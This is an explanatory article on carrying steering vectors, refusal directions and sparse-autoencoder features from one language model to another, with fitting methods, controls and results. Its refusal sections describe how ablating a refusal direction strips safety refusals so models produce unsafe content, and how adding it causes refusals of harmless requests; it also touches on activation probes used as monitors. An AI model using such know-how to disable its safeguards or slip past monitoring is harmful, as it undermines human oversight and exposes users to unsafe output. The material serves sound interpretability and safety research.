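# Transfer of steering vectors, refusal directions and sparse-autoencoder features between language models

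## What are steering vectors, refusal directions and sparse-autoencoder features, and what does it mean to transfer them?

A language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next. As it runs, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. Researchers have found that some patterns in those numbers correspond to recognisable things, such as the sentiment of a review, the language of a sentence, or whether the model is about to refuse a request. Often the pattern is a direction, or arrow, in the space of those numbers. Researchers can detect the concept by measuring how far the model's numbers point along the arrow, or change what the model does by adding the arrow to the numbers.

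Most of this work is done on one model at a time. A team that has found a refusal direction in one model normally has to take new measurements to find one in another. Transfer is the attempt to skip those measurements by using a direction from one model (the source) in another (the target).

### Activations and the residual stream

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a vector of numbers, the activation or hidden state, and it updates that vector layer by layer. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its result to what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running total the residual stream: the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. If $h^{(l)}$ is a token's activation at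 the start of layer $l$, then

$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}$$

where attention brings in information from other tokens and the feed-forward part works on each token alone. Since layers only add, whatever one layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. That makes the residual stream a natural place both to look for a concept and to interfere with it.

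### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction. An early hint came from word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, that all features a network uses are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version looks false. For example, some language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles, which a single direction cannot capture.

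The weak version has a great deal of support, but that support comes from particular concepts in particular models. One experiment in the survey looked for the board state inside a small model trained on records of the game Othello. Linear detectors for "black stone" against "white stone" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while detectors for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99% at one of the middle layers. The information was present, but the researchers had first looked for it by color instead of by player. Lee and colleagues also warn that a concept found as a direction in one model may not be a direction in a model with different training data or a different architecture. So transfer can fail from the start if the target model doesn't hold the concept as a direction, or if it holds a slightly different concept.

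### Finding, adding, removing and reading a direction

The commonest way to find a direction is the mean difference. Take texts that have the concept and texts that lack it, average the activations of each group, and subtract:

$$v = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

Adding $v$ to the activations while the model runs is steering, with a number $\alpha$ that sets the strength:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Ablation does the opposite job. It deletes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction. With $\hat r$ for the direction scaled to length 1,

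$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r$$

And a probe turns an activation into a score by multiplying it, entry by entry, with a direction $w$ and summing:

$$s = w \cdot h$$

A toy model with two numbers per token illustrates the mean difference, probing, steering and ablation. Suppose the average activation is (5, 4) with the concept and (1, 4) without it. The mean difference is (4, 0), and the unit direction is (1, 0). For a new activation (3, 7), the probe score along the unit direction is 3. Steering adds the mean difference at strength 1 and gives (7, 7), while ablating the unit direction gives (0, 7). Neither changes the second number, which is unrelated to the concept.

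Models seem to store many more concepts than they have dimensions, using overlapping directions. This is called superposition. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), a direction estimated from a limited set of contrasting texts can therefore pick up other concepts that happened to occur with the intended one.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that a steering vector and a probe are different kinds of object, even though both are lists of numbers of the same length. Suppose somebody rewrites a model so that every activation is twice as long and the later layers compensate. The steering vector then has to double to have the same effect, while the probe has to halve to give the same score. Any method that moves directions between models has to account for this difference.

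Even within one model, a direction can be good at detecting a concept and poor at changing it, or the other way round. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested this in three open models in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. In Google's Gemma-3-12B, the mean difference for truthfulness was a poor detector. Its AUROC, the chance that a random true answer scores above a random false one, was about 0.60, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.97 for the best probe. Adding the same mean difference still shifted Gemma toward true answers, about as strongly as the corresponding vector shifted Qwen3.5-9B.

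### The refusal direction

The best-known direction of this kind concerns refusal. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied how models represent this behaviour internally. They examined 13 open chat models from five model lines, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and computed the difference between each model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions.

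Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals, and the models produced content that a separate safety classifier marked as unsafe. Adding the direction made the models start refusing harmless requests. One declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. A single direction thus seemed both necessary and sufficient for refusal in models from several developers.

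Arditi and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of the 13 models and did not test whether a direction from one model works in another. The same method worked on all 13, which is a reason to hope that the directions correspond across models, but it is quite possible that they do not transfer.

Later work also suggests that a single refusal direction is a simplification. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares directions for 11 categories of refusal and finds typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Steering along any of these directions nevertheless produced much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones.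 According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from a direction for refusing, so a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it. Two teams that each transfer "the refusal direction" may therefore be transferring different directions.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

Computing a mean difference requires a person to name the concept and collect the texts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is instead trained on a large set of activations to find directions that can reconstruct them, without anyone specifying in advance what the directions should represent.

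Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders partly because single neurons make poor units of analysis. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) notes that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and that there is little reason to expect concepts in the residual stream to line up with individual coordinates. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used one to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

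An SAE has two halves. The encoder computes a strength for each feature $i$, and the decoder adds the features up again:

$$f_i(h) = \sigma(e_i \cdot h + b_i), \qquad \hat h = \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(h)\, d_i + b$$

The size of the dictionary, $M$, is much larger than the number of entries in $h$. Each entry of the dictionary is a feature, and it is active on a token when its strength is above zero. The function $\sigma$ sets weak strengths to zero, for example by keeping only the $k$ largest. Training brings the rebuilt activation $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping only a few features active on any token.

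Each feature therefore has two directions. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) describes $e_i$ as the direction that detects the feature and $d_i$ as the direction that represents it in the activation. These correspond to the probe and the steering vector, so transferring an SAE to another model means transferring both directions correctly. Features can also be used for steering. Anthropic researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and increasing its activation pushed the model's answers toward the bridge.

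### Why a vector from one model means nothing in another

The most obvious obstacle to transfer is that activations can differ in size between models. They have hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and a vector with 1,280 entries cannot be added to an activation with 4,096.

A steering vector can fail to transfer even between models of equal width, because the coordinate axes are arbitrary. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) took a transformer whose normalisation step they had adjusted so that it did not depend on the axes, and applied a random rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. The test loss stayed at about 3.02, with differences much smaller than those between training runs with different random seeds. The rotated model behaves like the original, but its activations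 are different lists of numbers, so a steering vector copied from the original would point in a meaningless direction. Transfer between two separately trained models is harder, because nobody knows the rotation between them, or whether a rotation is enough.

In ordinarily trained transformers, though, a few coordinates have values up to 20 times larger than the rest. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tentatively attribute this to the Adam optimizer, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts each coordinate separately. This makes the axes slightly less arbitrary, but it is no reason to expect the fifth coordinate in one model to match the fifth in another.

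Activations also differ in scale between models. Sadeghi and Becker found that the typical length of an activation at the layer they studied was about 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, 40 in Qwen3.5-9B and 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B, so a steering vector large enough to overwhelm Llama would have no noticeable effect on Gemma.

Layer numbers do not correspond across models either. Llama and Qwen have 32 layers in this comparison and Gemma has 48, so Sadeghi and Becker matched layers by relative depth, using layer 14 in Llama and Qwen and layer 21 in Gemma. Relative depth is only a rough guide, since the truthfulness vector steered best at layer 10 in Llama and layer 14 in Qwen.

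Finally, each model family tends to have its own tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. A word that is one token for one model may be three for another, so activations can't always be matched token by token. A common workaround is to compare the activations at the last token of the same text, when both models have read all of it.

### Three things called transfer

The literature uses the word "transfer" for three different operations, and they succeed or fail for different reasons.

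Copying means using the vector unchanged in the second model. The two models' activations must have the same width, and copying makes most sense when the models share the same axes, as a base model and the chat model fine-tuned from it may well do. For instance, researchers have taken SAEs trained on a base model and run them on its chat version to see what chat training changed.

Mapping means fitting a function that turns the source model's activations into the target's, then sending the direction through it. The usual choice is an affine map, a matrix plus a constant shift:

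$$h_B \approx M h_A + c$$

A steering vector $v$ is a difference between two activations, so the map's shift cancels and the transferred vector is $Mv$. The matrix does not have to be square, so the models can have different widths, and fitting it between chosen layers allows them to have different numbers of layers. Chen and colleagues use maps of this kind between small and large models of the same family. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) suggests that this may work because models express one universal set of features, each model in its own coordinates.

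Matching means looking for a counterpart that the target model already has, without moving anything from the source model. For example, a researcher can check which feature in the target's SAE is active on the same tokens as a given feature in the source's. A crosscoder, an SAE trained on two models at once, does this matching during training by learning one list of features for both models, with a separate direction in each model for every feature. A good match is evidence that both models learned the concept, but features that are active on the same text may still have different effects when used for steering.

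Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) argue in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* that a flexible map, unlike copying, could construct the target model's refusal direction even if the two models shared nothing, because it has thousands of adjustable numbers per output coordinate. They therefore also test a Procrustes map, which can rotate the space but cannot reshape it.

### How to tell whether a transfer worked

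The most obvious test of transfer is to compare the target model's behavior with and without the transferred vector. If the behavior is the same, nothing has transferred.

Steering has to be compared with a random direction, because pushing a model hard in any direction changes something about its behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker steered their three models toward "I don't know", each with its own vector, on questions where the model's wrong answers varied from one try to the next. The share of abstentions rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. A random direction that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. Without that control, some of the random effect would have counted as success. Mapping experiments can use stricter controls. Bosco and Srinivasan send the random direction through the same map, and *The Platonic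 Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) adds a rotation fitted on deliberately mismatched pairs of concepts, which checks whether the map itself produces the effect regardless of what goes in.

The most demanding yardstick is the native direction, the one that researchers get by running the ordinary recipe in the target itself. Sadeghi and Becker express the result as a ratio,

$$\rho = \frac{\text{effect of the transferred direction in the target}}{\text{effect of the native direction in the target}}$$

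so that 1 means as good as native and 0.5 half as good. For probes they subtract 0.5 from both AUROC values before dividing, since guessing already earns 0.5. A native probe at 0.95 and a transferred one at 0.86 give 0.36/0.45, or 0.8.

*Atlas-Alignment* (2025) treats the native vector as an apparent upper bound, which is reasonable since it was computed from the target's own data. The bound isn't strict, because a native direction estimated from poor data can perform worse than a transferred one. The ratio of transferred to native effect also becomes unreliable where the native direction has little effect. In Llama, the truthfulness vector shifted the model's preference for true answers, measured as a difference in log-likelihood, by 0.333 at layer 14 but only 0.011 at layer 28. A transferred vector could therefore match it at layer 28 while having almost no effect.

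## How is a direction carried from one model into another?

Researchers usually run the same text through both models and fit a map between the resulting pairs of activations. They then apply the map to the direction and set a new strength for it in the target model.

### Pairing the activations

Chen and colleagues mapped between smaller and larger models of the same family, using pairs from Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2. They ran both models in each pair on 180,000 samples of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, using up to 512 tokens of each sample (128 for Gemma). The two models share a tokenizer, so they split the text into the same tokens, and each token position gives one pair of activations. At 512 tokens per sample, that makes up to 92 million pairs.

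Pairing activations token by token doesn't work when the tokenizers differ, which *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* names as a major obstacle to transfer across model families. Pairing only the last token of each text avoids this problem, but it gives one pair per text instead of one per token. Sadeghi and Becker, whose three models come from different families, fitted their maps on 12,800 pairs, using each of 6,400 sentences once in full and once cut in half. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, used only 1,030 training conversations.

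The number of activation pairs matters because the map has many unknowns. If the source model has 4,096 numbers per activation, an affine map has 4,097 unknowns for every number it predicts. Millions of varied pairs can determine those unknowns. With a thousand pairs, infinitely many maps fit the data perfectly and most of them would do badly on new text, so the fitting method needs another criterion for choosing among them.

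The choice of training text matters too. Chen and colleagues trained on ordinary web pages, which lack the special markers that separate the turns of a chat. They suspect this is why vectors for following formatting instructions, which they computed at the end of chat prompts, transferred less well than vectors for the response language. Sadeghi and Becker deliberately fitted their maps on neutral sentences unrelated to truthfulness or sentiment, the concepts they later tested. The maps predicted 48–70% of the variation in the target model's activations on new neutral sentences, but only 13–47% on texts about the concepts. Some of the loss in a transfer may therefore come from a poor map rather than a real difference between the models.

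### Choosing the layers

Chen and colleagues compared one layer of the smaller model with every layer of the larger one, using SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis). SVCCA first keeps the directions along which each layer's activations vary most and discards the rest as noise. It then searches, one pair at a time, for pairs of directions, one in each model, along which activations rise and fall together over the same tokens. The score is the average correlation across these pairs. The models can use different axes because SVCCA searches for directions within each model's own space.

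Choosing the layer with the highest score paired layer 6 of GPT-2 small with layer 10 of GPT-2 medium, and layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B with layer 33 of Gemma-2-9B. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and GPT-2 medium has 24, so matching by relative depth would have paired layer 6 with layer 12. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* generally matches layers by relative depth, but for refusal it first searches for layers where steering works in each model and then fits a map between them.

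Both approaches assume that a layer has a single counterpart. Sudakov and colleagues tested this by training a small network that builds each layer of one model from a weighted mix of all the layers of another, with weights that depend on the prompt. They trained it on 42 ordered pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Early layers mostly matched early layers and late layers mostly matched late layers, but each layer drew on a band of neighbouring layers in the other model. They scored the maps by checking which real activations lay nearest to a mapped one. For models of similar size, one of these scores was 0.83 with the learned mix and 0.73 when layers were matched by relative depth. Limiting the mix to one source layer per target layer made all of these scores worse.

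A map between two single layers loses some accuracy. Most researchers who work on directions accept this loss because a single matrix makes it possible to carry a vector from one model to another. The network of Sudakov and colleagues includes a nonlinear step, so there is no matrix to apply to a direction. They instead map one model's activations into the other model's space, where a probe or steering vector already exists.

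### Four ways to fit the map

**Ridge regression** is the simplest. Sadeghi and Becker choose the matrix $M$ and shift $c$ that minimise

$$\sum_x \lVert h_B(x) - M h_A(x) - c \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert M \rVert_F^2$$

The first term is the prediction error over the texts $x$. The second is the sum of the squared entries of $M$, multiplied by a penalty strength $\lambda$ chosen on 3,200 texts held out of the fit. The penalty solves the problem of too few pairs by favouring maps with small entries. Ridge regression has an exact solution, so no training is needed. Mapping back the other way takes a second regression with the models swapped. The second map is not the inverse of the first, which has no inverse when the models have different widths.

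**The two-way stitch** of Chen and colleagues trains both directions together. Call the map from the smaller model A up to the larger model B $T_\uparrow$, and the map down $T_\downarrow$. Each is a matrix plus a shift, and training minimises

$$\lVert T_\uparrow(h_A) - h_B \rVert^2 + \lVert T_\downarrow(h_B) - h_A \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(h_A)) - h_A \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(h_B)) - h_B \rVert^2$$

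with each term averaged over the numbers in the activation. The last two terms penalise round trips that don't return to where they started. Chen and colleagues tried several values of $\alpha$ and settled on 1. They included the round trips partly because they wanted to move whole sparse autoencoders, which requires going down from B to A, applying the autoencoder there, and coming back up. The inversion can't be perfect. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers per activation and Gemma-2-9B has 3,584, so anything that passes through the smaller model comes back confined to at most 2,304 of the larger model's dimensions.

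The test measures how much the transfer worsens prediction. It runs the early layers of one model, applies the map, and finishes the computation in a second model. The score is the prediction loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token, so lower is better. The percentages below compare this loss with the second model's own loss.

| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
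|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9.1%) |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) |

Going from Gemma 2B into 9B adds 0.92 to the loss, which cuts the probability of the correct next token by a factor of about 2.5 on (geometric) average. Going from 9B into 2B adds 0.21, a factor of about 1.2. Chen and colleagues consider these losses close to the originals and attribute the gap mainly to the smaller model, which limits how much information can pass through. That fits GPT-2, where the stitched model has almost exactly the same loss as GPT-2 small alone. It doesn't fully explain Gemma or Pythia, where going from the smaller model into the larger one gives a higher loss than the smaller model alone, so the transfer itself must add some loss. Round trips that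 start and end in the smaller model raise the loss by less than 1% in all three families, while those that start and end in the larger one raise it by 1.4% for GPT-2 and 13% for Gemma.

However, the loss figures cover the whole activation, so a map can preserve a single direction well despite a high average loss, or distort it badly despite a low one.

**A Procrustes map** allows only rotation and reflection. After subtracting each model's average activation, it is the $Q$ that minimises $\sum_x \lVert h_B(x) - Q h_A(x) \rVert^2$ subject to $Q^\top Q = I$, a constraint that preserves all lengths and angles. $Q$ is computed from the matrix of covariances between B's coordinates and A's. This matrix splits into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, $U S V^\top$, and dropping the stretch gives $Q = UV^\top$. If B is narrower than A, $Q$ also has to discard some dimensions. For probes,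 Sadeghi and Becker found that a rotation did about as well as ridge regression in 10 of 12 combinations of concept and model pair, and clearly worse in the two that carried sentiment into Gemma. They did not try steering with the rotation.

**Emb2Emb** uses no paired activations at all. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, start from the fact that every model contains a table with one vector $u_i$ for each token in its vocabulary. At the end of its computation the model scores each possible next token by $h \cdot u_i$. They take these vectors for 100,000 tokens that both models share and find the matrix $A$ that minimises

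$$\sum_i \lVert u_i^{B} - A\, u_i^{A} \rVert^2$$

$A$ is then applied directly to steering vectors from any layer. Fitting $A$ requires the two models to share a tokenizer, because entry $i$ must be the same token in both tables.

Lee and colleagues explain why this can work even though steering vectors come from the middle of a model and the table applies only at the end. Adding $u_i$ to the final activation raises the score of token $i$, and layers only add to the residual stream, so a vector added at an earlier layer can still affect the final activation. They also found that, in a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, the reverse of a vector for short-sighted choices lay closest to tokens such as "wait", "delay" and "future".

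Emb2Emb depends on the angles between token embeddings being similar in both models. Lee and colleagues compared these angles for 20,000 tokens and found strong agreement within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families but much less within Gemma 2. Some larger Llama models use separate embedding tables for reading input tokens and scoring output tokens. Their output tables agreed well with those of other Llama models, but their input tables agreed poorly.

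| Method | What the fit uses | Allowed maps | Different tokenizers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | Paired activations | Any matrix and shift, with small entries preferred | Yes, by pairing last tokens |
| Two-way stitch | Paired activations, both directions at once | Any matrix and shift, with near-inverse pairs preferred | Not tested |
| Procrustes | Paired activations | Rotation and reflection | Yes, by pairing last tokens |
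| Emb2Emb | Output-token tables | Any matrix | No |

### Why steering vectors and probes need different rules

Suppose the map from A to B is $h_B \approx M h_A + c$. Steering moves A's activation from $h_A$ to $h_A + v$. The corresponding movement in B is

$$M(h_A + v) + c - (M h_A + c) = Mv$$

The shift $c$ appears on both sides and cancels. For the same reason, the transferred mean difference equals the difference between the two mapped averages. The formula in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* instead adds the shift to the transferred vector. Taken literally, that would turn a zero vector into a steering vector, and opposite directions would no longer stay opposite. Chen and colleagues leave the shift out, as do Sadeghi and Becker.

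A probe has a different job. It has to give B's activations the scores that it gave A's, so the calculation starts in B and needs the reverse map, $h_A \approx N h_B + d$. Substituting this into the probe score gives

$$w \cdot h_A \approx w \cdot (N h_B + d) = (N^\top w) \cdot h_B + w \cdot d$$

So the probe for B is $N^\top w$, the transpose of the reverse map applied to the old probe. The constant $w \cdot d$ shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect the AUROC. But if a monitor raises an alarm above a fixed score, its threshold has to be adjusted for the constant.

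Suppose model A has two numbers per activation, and model B has the same activations with the first number doubled and the second halved. The vector (1, 1) in A then becomes (2, 0.5) in B if it is a steering vector, and (0.5, 2) if it is a probe.

To check this, take the activation (3, 7) in A, which maps to (6, 3.5) in B. The probe (1, 1) gives 10 in A, and (0.5, 2) gives 3 + 7 = 10 in B. Steering A by (1, 1) leads to (4, 8), which maps to (8, 4) in B, and adding (2, 0.5) to (6, 3.5) also gives (8, 4). Using the wrong rule raises no error, because the vector still has the right number of entries, but the results are wrong. If (2, 0.5) were used as the probe, the activations (3, 7) and (7, 3) would score 13.75 and 28.75 in B, although both score 10 in A.

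The two rules agree for every vector only if the map is a rotation or reflection. The inverse of such a map is its transpose, so transposing the reverse map gives back the forward map. If the map also scales all vectors by the same factor, the two rules' results differ only in length.

Sadeghi and Becker deliberately used the steering rule, which is the wrong one for probes, to carry probes between models. Probes carried into Gemma this way achieved between −10% and 17% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probes, compared with 86–91% under the correct rule. The wrong rule did less damage between Llama and Qwen, and from Gemma into either, where probes kept 62–87%. A transfer test on only one pair of models might therefore miss the mistake. An SAE feature needs both rules because it has two directions.

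Emb2Emb may map steering vectors incorrectly, because it fits its map between the two models' tables of token output vectors. These vectors behave like probes, since a token's score is the dot product of its output vector with the final activation. In the example above, the fit would send the steering vector (1, 1) to (0.5, 2) instead of (2, 0.5). So Emb2Emb should work best where the two models' spaces are close to rotations of each other. It could also work for steering vectors that act mainly by promoting certain tokens, because it maps a sum of token vectors in A to the corresponding sum in B.

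### Setting the strength again

The length of a transferred vector depends on the map and on the scale of the target's activations, so researchers usually discard it. Chen and colleagues scale the transferred vector to length 1 and then set the activation's component along it to a fixed value $\bar z$:

$$h' = h + (\bar z - h \cdot v)\, v$$

For steering a model into French, for example, $\bar z$ is the average of $h \cdot v$ over French tokens in the target model. This form of transfer still requires some French text and measurements in the target model, but not a new direction.

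Sadeghi and Becker set the strength as a fraction of the activation's length. To control for side effects, they run the target on 200 neutral sentences, measure how much the steering changes its next-token predictions, and compare all directions at the same amount of change. They set that amount to the change caused by the target's own mean difference at a chosen strength. This is a fair way to compare transferred and native directions, but someone using transfer to avoid computing the native direction would have to set the amount another way. Lee and colleagues adjusted a multiplier instead, using 20 for the three smaller GPT-2 models and 4 for the largest.

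### How a flexible map can manufacture a match

An affine map can transfer a refusal direction even if models A and B have nothing in common except that each has one kind of activation for harmful prompts and another for harmless ones. When the map is fitted on a mixture of both kinds of prompt, the best way to reduce the error is to send A's average harmful activation to B's, and A's average harmless activation to B's. Subtracting the averages, as above, shows that the same map sends A's refusal direction roughly to B's. The transferred direction will work because the fit has in effect rebuilt B's own direction from B's own activations. Its success therefore shows only that both models distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

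Bosco and Srinivasan argue that their Procrustes map rules this out because a rotation has no freedom to construct the target's direction. I think that is too strong if "no freedom" is meant literally, since a rotation can turn any single direction onto any other.

A rotation can't line up many directions at once when the angles between them differ in the two models, so it is a real constraint if the fitting texts vary in many ways. But Bosco and Srinivasan collected their pairs from harmful and harmless prompts, and if those pairs vary mainly in harmfulness, a rotation, too, would line up the two refusal directions first.

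They also fitted the rotation on mismatched pairs, with A's activation from one prompt and B's from another. The AUROC of the transferred harm probe fell from 1.00 to 0.33, so the result depends on correct pairing. This doesn't settle the objection, because correct pairs of harmful and harmless prompts also carry information about which activations belong to harmful prompts. Sadeghi and Becker remove that information by fitting on neutral text. The transferred direction can then work only if the correspondence learned from ordinary sentences also holds for the concept.

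As a control, Bosco and Srinivasan send a random direction through the map, then remove any part of the result that lies along the target's refusal direction. This keeps the map from adding refusal to the control, so the control measures the effect of an unrelated direction on the target. But it also hides one sign that the map itself created a match. A map that turns every input partly toward refusal would do the same to random directions, and the removal deletes that part.

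Sadeghi and Becker compare the carried direction with a shuffled-label control. They shuffle the labels on model A's texts, compute the mean difference, carry it into model B, and measure its cosine similarity to B's own direction. In 10 of 12 cases, the real direction was closer to B's own than 95% of the shuffled ones were, with cosines of 0.53 to 0.81. The 95% mark for shuffled directions ranged from 0.12 to 0.66, so a cosine of 0.6 could be good evidence of a match for one pair of models but not for another. In the other two cases, sentiment carried into Gemma from Llama and from Qwen, the cosines were −0.17 and −0.02, no better than with shuffled labels. Those two vectors still steered Gemma about 70% as strongly as its own direction did.

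## How well does a steering vector work after it has been carried over?

Within one model family, a transferred steering vector often has most of the effect of the target model's own vector, but for some behaviours it has almost none. There is less evidence about transfer between families. The studies measure success in such different ways that their results can't be ranked on one scale.

Transferring steering between models is an older idea than most of the methods above. In 2023 Han and colleagues published LM-Steer, which steers a model by applying a learned matrix to its output embeddings. They trained the matrix on GPT-2 Large to reduce toxic text, then used a linear map between the models' embeddings to transfer it to models of other sizes, up to GPT-J with 6 billion parameters. It reduced toxicity in those models too. But LM-Steer acts only at the end of the computation, so this result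 doesn't show whether a direction from a middle layer would transfer.

### Response language in Gemma 2

Chen and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B to answer English prompts in another language. For each of 20 European languages, they used parallel texts from the European Parliament and took the mean difference between tokens of that language and English tokens. They gave the steered model 163 prompts with no instruction to reply in that language, and ran an automatic language detector on the replies. Without steering, at most 1% of the replies were in the intended language.

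The table gives the percentage of replies in the intended language for some of the 20 languages.

| Language | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 83 | 81 | 79 |
| Spanish | 80 | 69 | 74 | 69 |
| French | 9 | 69 | 83 | 77 |
| Italian | 7 | 56 | 69 | 60 |
| Swedish | 79 | 31 | 69 | 48 |
| Greek | 87 | 4 | 85 | 48 |
| Czech | 55 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
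| Latvian | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Average of all 20 | 32 | 22 | 54 | 29 |

The averages are misleading because the languages fall into two groups. In each direction, the transferred vector put more than half of the replies into the target language only for German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese. From 2B to 9B, it put 1% of replies or fewer into the target language for 11 of the other 14 languages.

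The Czech failure is more informative, because both models have a Czech vector that works and yet the map fails to connect the two. Chen and colleagues found that languages more common in OpenWebText, the web pages on which they fitted the map, tended to transfer better. This suggests that the map is at fault. Czech contributes almost nothing to the average error that the fit minimises, so the map can get Czech badly wrong without raising that error much. Fitting the map on multilingual text would be an easy way to test this.

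For French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, the transferred vectors worked six to eight times as often as the native ones in the 9B model. The 9B model can be steered into French, so the problem was with its own French vector or the strength used with it. The cause is unclear, but the result shows that a native vector's performance is not always an upper bound on a transferred one's.

Vectors for following formatting instructions, such as writing everything in capitals, transferred less well. Chen and colleagues fitted a new map between the chat versions of the two models for this test. The transferred vectors often beat no steering and sometimes matched the native vectors, but never beat them. Transfer from 2B to 9B was generally weak. Vectors for instructions about capital letters transferred best. Some vectors came from only about 10 pairs of examples, so they were noisy even before mapping,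 and the confidence intervals are wide.

### Refusal and answer choices in Gemma 2

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* also studies Gemma-2-2B and 9B, with a wider range of behaviours. In one example, a vector from the 2B model steers the 9B model to talk more about dogs. Given a text about someone spreading confusion, the unsteered model continued with a remark about a new religion, while the steered model wrote about a dog-catcher and fleas.

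The researchers compared two methods of transferring such a behaviour from the 2B model to the 9B model. The first maps the 2B model's activations to the 9B model's activations. The second fits a linear map from the feature strengths of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the 2B model to the 9B model's activations. They took features for capital letters, dogs and French from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, and passed them through the second map. This steered the 9B model more effectively than the first method.

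Their explanation is that the second route loses less information. Mapping raw activations only works if the feature strengths can still be recovered from the activation, and that recovery is imperfect. The algebra suggests a further reason. Write $f$ for the list of feature strengths in the 2B model, so that the second map is

$$h_{9B} \approx C f + p$$

Turning up feature $i$ alone adds column $i$ of $C$ to the 9B activation. The fit sets that column using the 9B model's own activations on text where the feature was active, so the second route is close to finding each feature again inside the 9B model. Its map also has more parameters, since an SAE has many more features than an activation has entries, and its error on held-out text was lower (5.44 against 5.94). The second route's advantage is useful for steering, but it is weaker evidence that the two models' activation spaces line up.

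For refusal, the researchers computed the mean difference between 128 harmless and 128 harmful prompts in each model and transferred each vector to the other model. They gave the steered models harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 rate each reply as harmless or harmful. According to the paper, the transferred vector had the same effect as the native one in both directions. Each score is an average over only 15 replies. If half of the replies are harmless, the standard error is about 13 percentage points, so the test could detect a complete failure but not a modest loss. Harmlessness is also only a proxy for refusal, which the researchers used because GPT-4.1 kept answering "no" when they asked whether the model had refused.

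The last test uses 13 sets of two-choice questions about traits such as narcissism or willingness to accept correction. For each question, the researchers measured the difference between the 9B model's scores (logits) for the two answers, under both native and transferred steering. They then correlated the two sets of differences. The average correlations ranged from 0.73 for a preference for short-term rewards to 0.98 for a belief that no human is watching.

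These correlations are weaker evidence of transfer than they appear, because a transferred vector with no effect could also produce a high correlation. Suppose the unsteered model's differences on three questions are 1, 3 and 5, and the native vector raises each by 1. A transferred vector with no effect would leave them at 1, 3 and 5, which correlate perfectly with the native vector's 2, 4 and 6. Most of the variation comes from the questions themselves, so it appears whichever vector is used. The paper also reports small squared differences between the two sets of scores, but a vector with no effect would produce these too if the native vector had little effect. A random vector would show how much agreement to expect without successful transfer, but the paper doesn't report one for this test.

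Every map listed in the paper joins layer 20 of the 2B model to layer 20 of the 9B model, while the search by Chen and colleagues paired layer 20 of the 2B model with layer 33 of the 9B model. Steering worked well with both pairings, which suggests that the choice of layer doesn't matter much, at least for strong behaviours.

### Llama 3 and GPT-2

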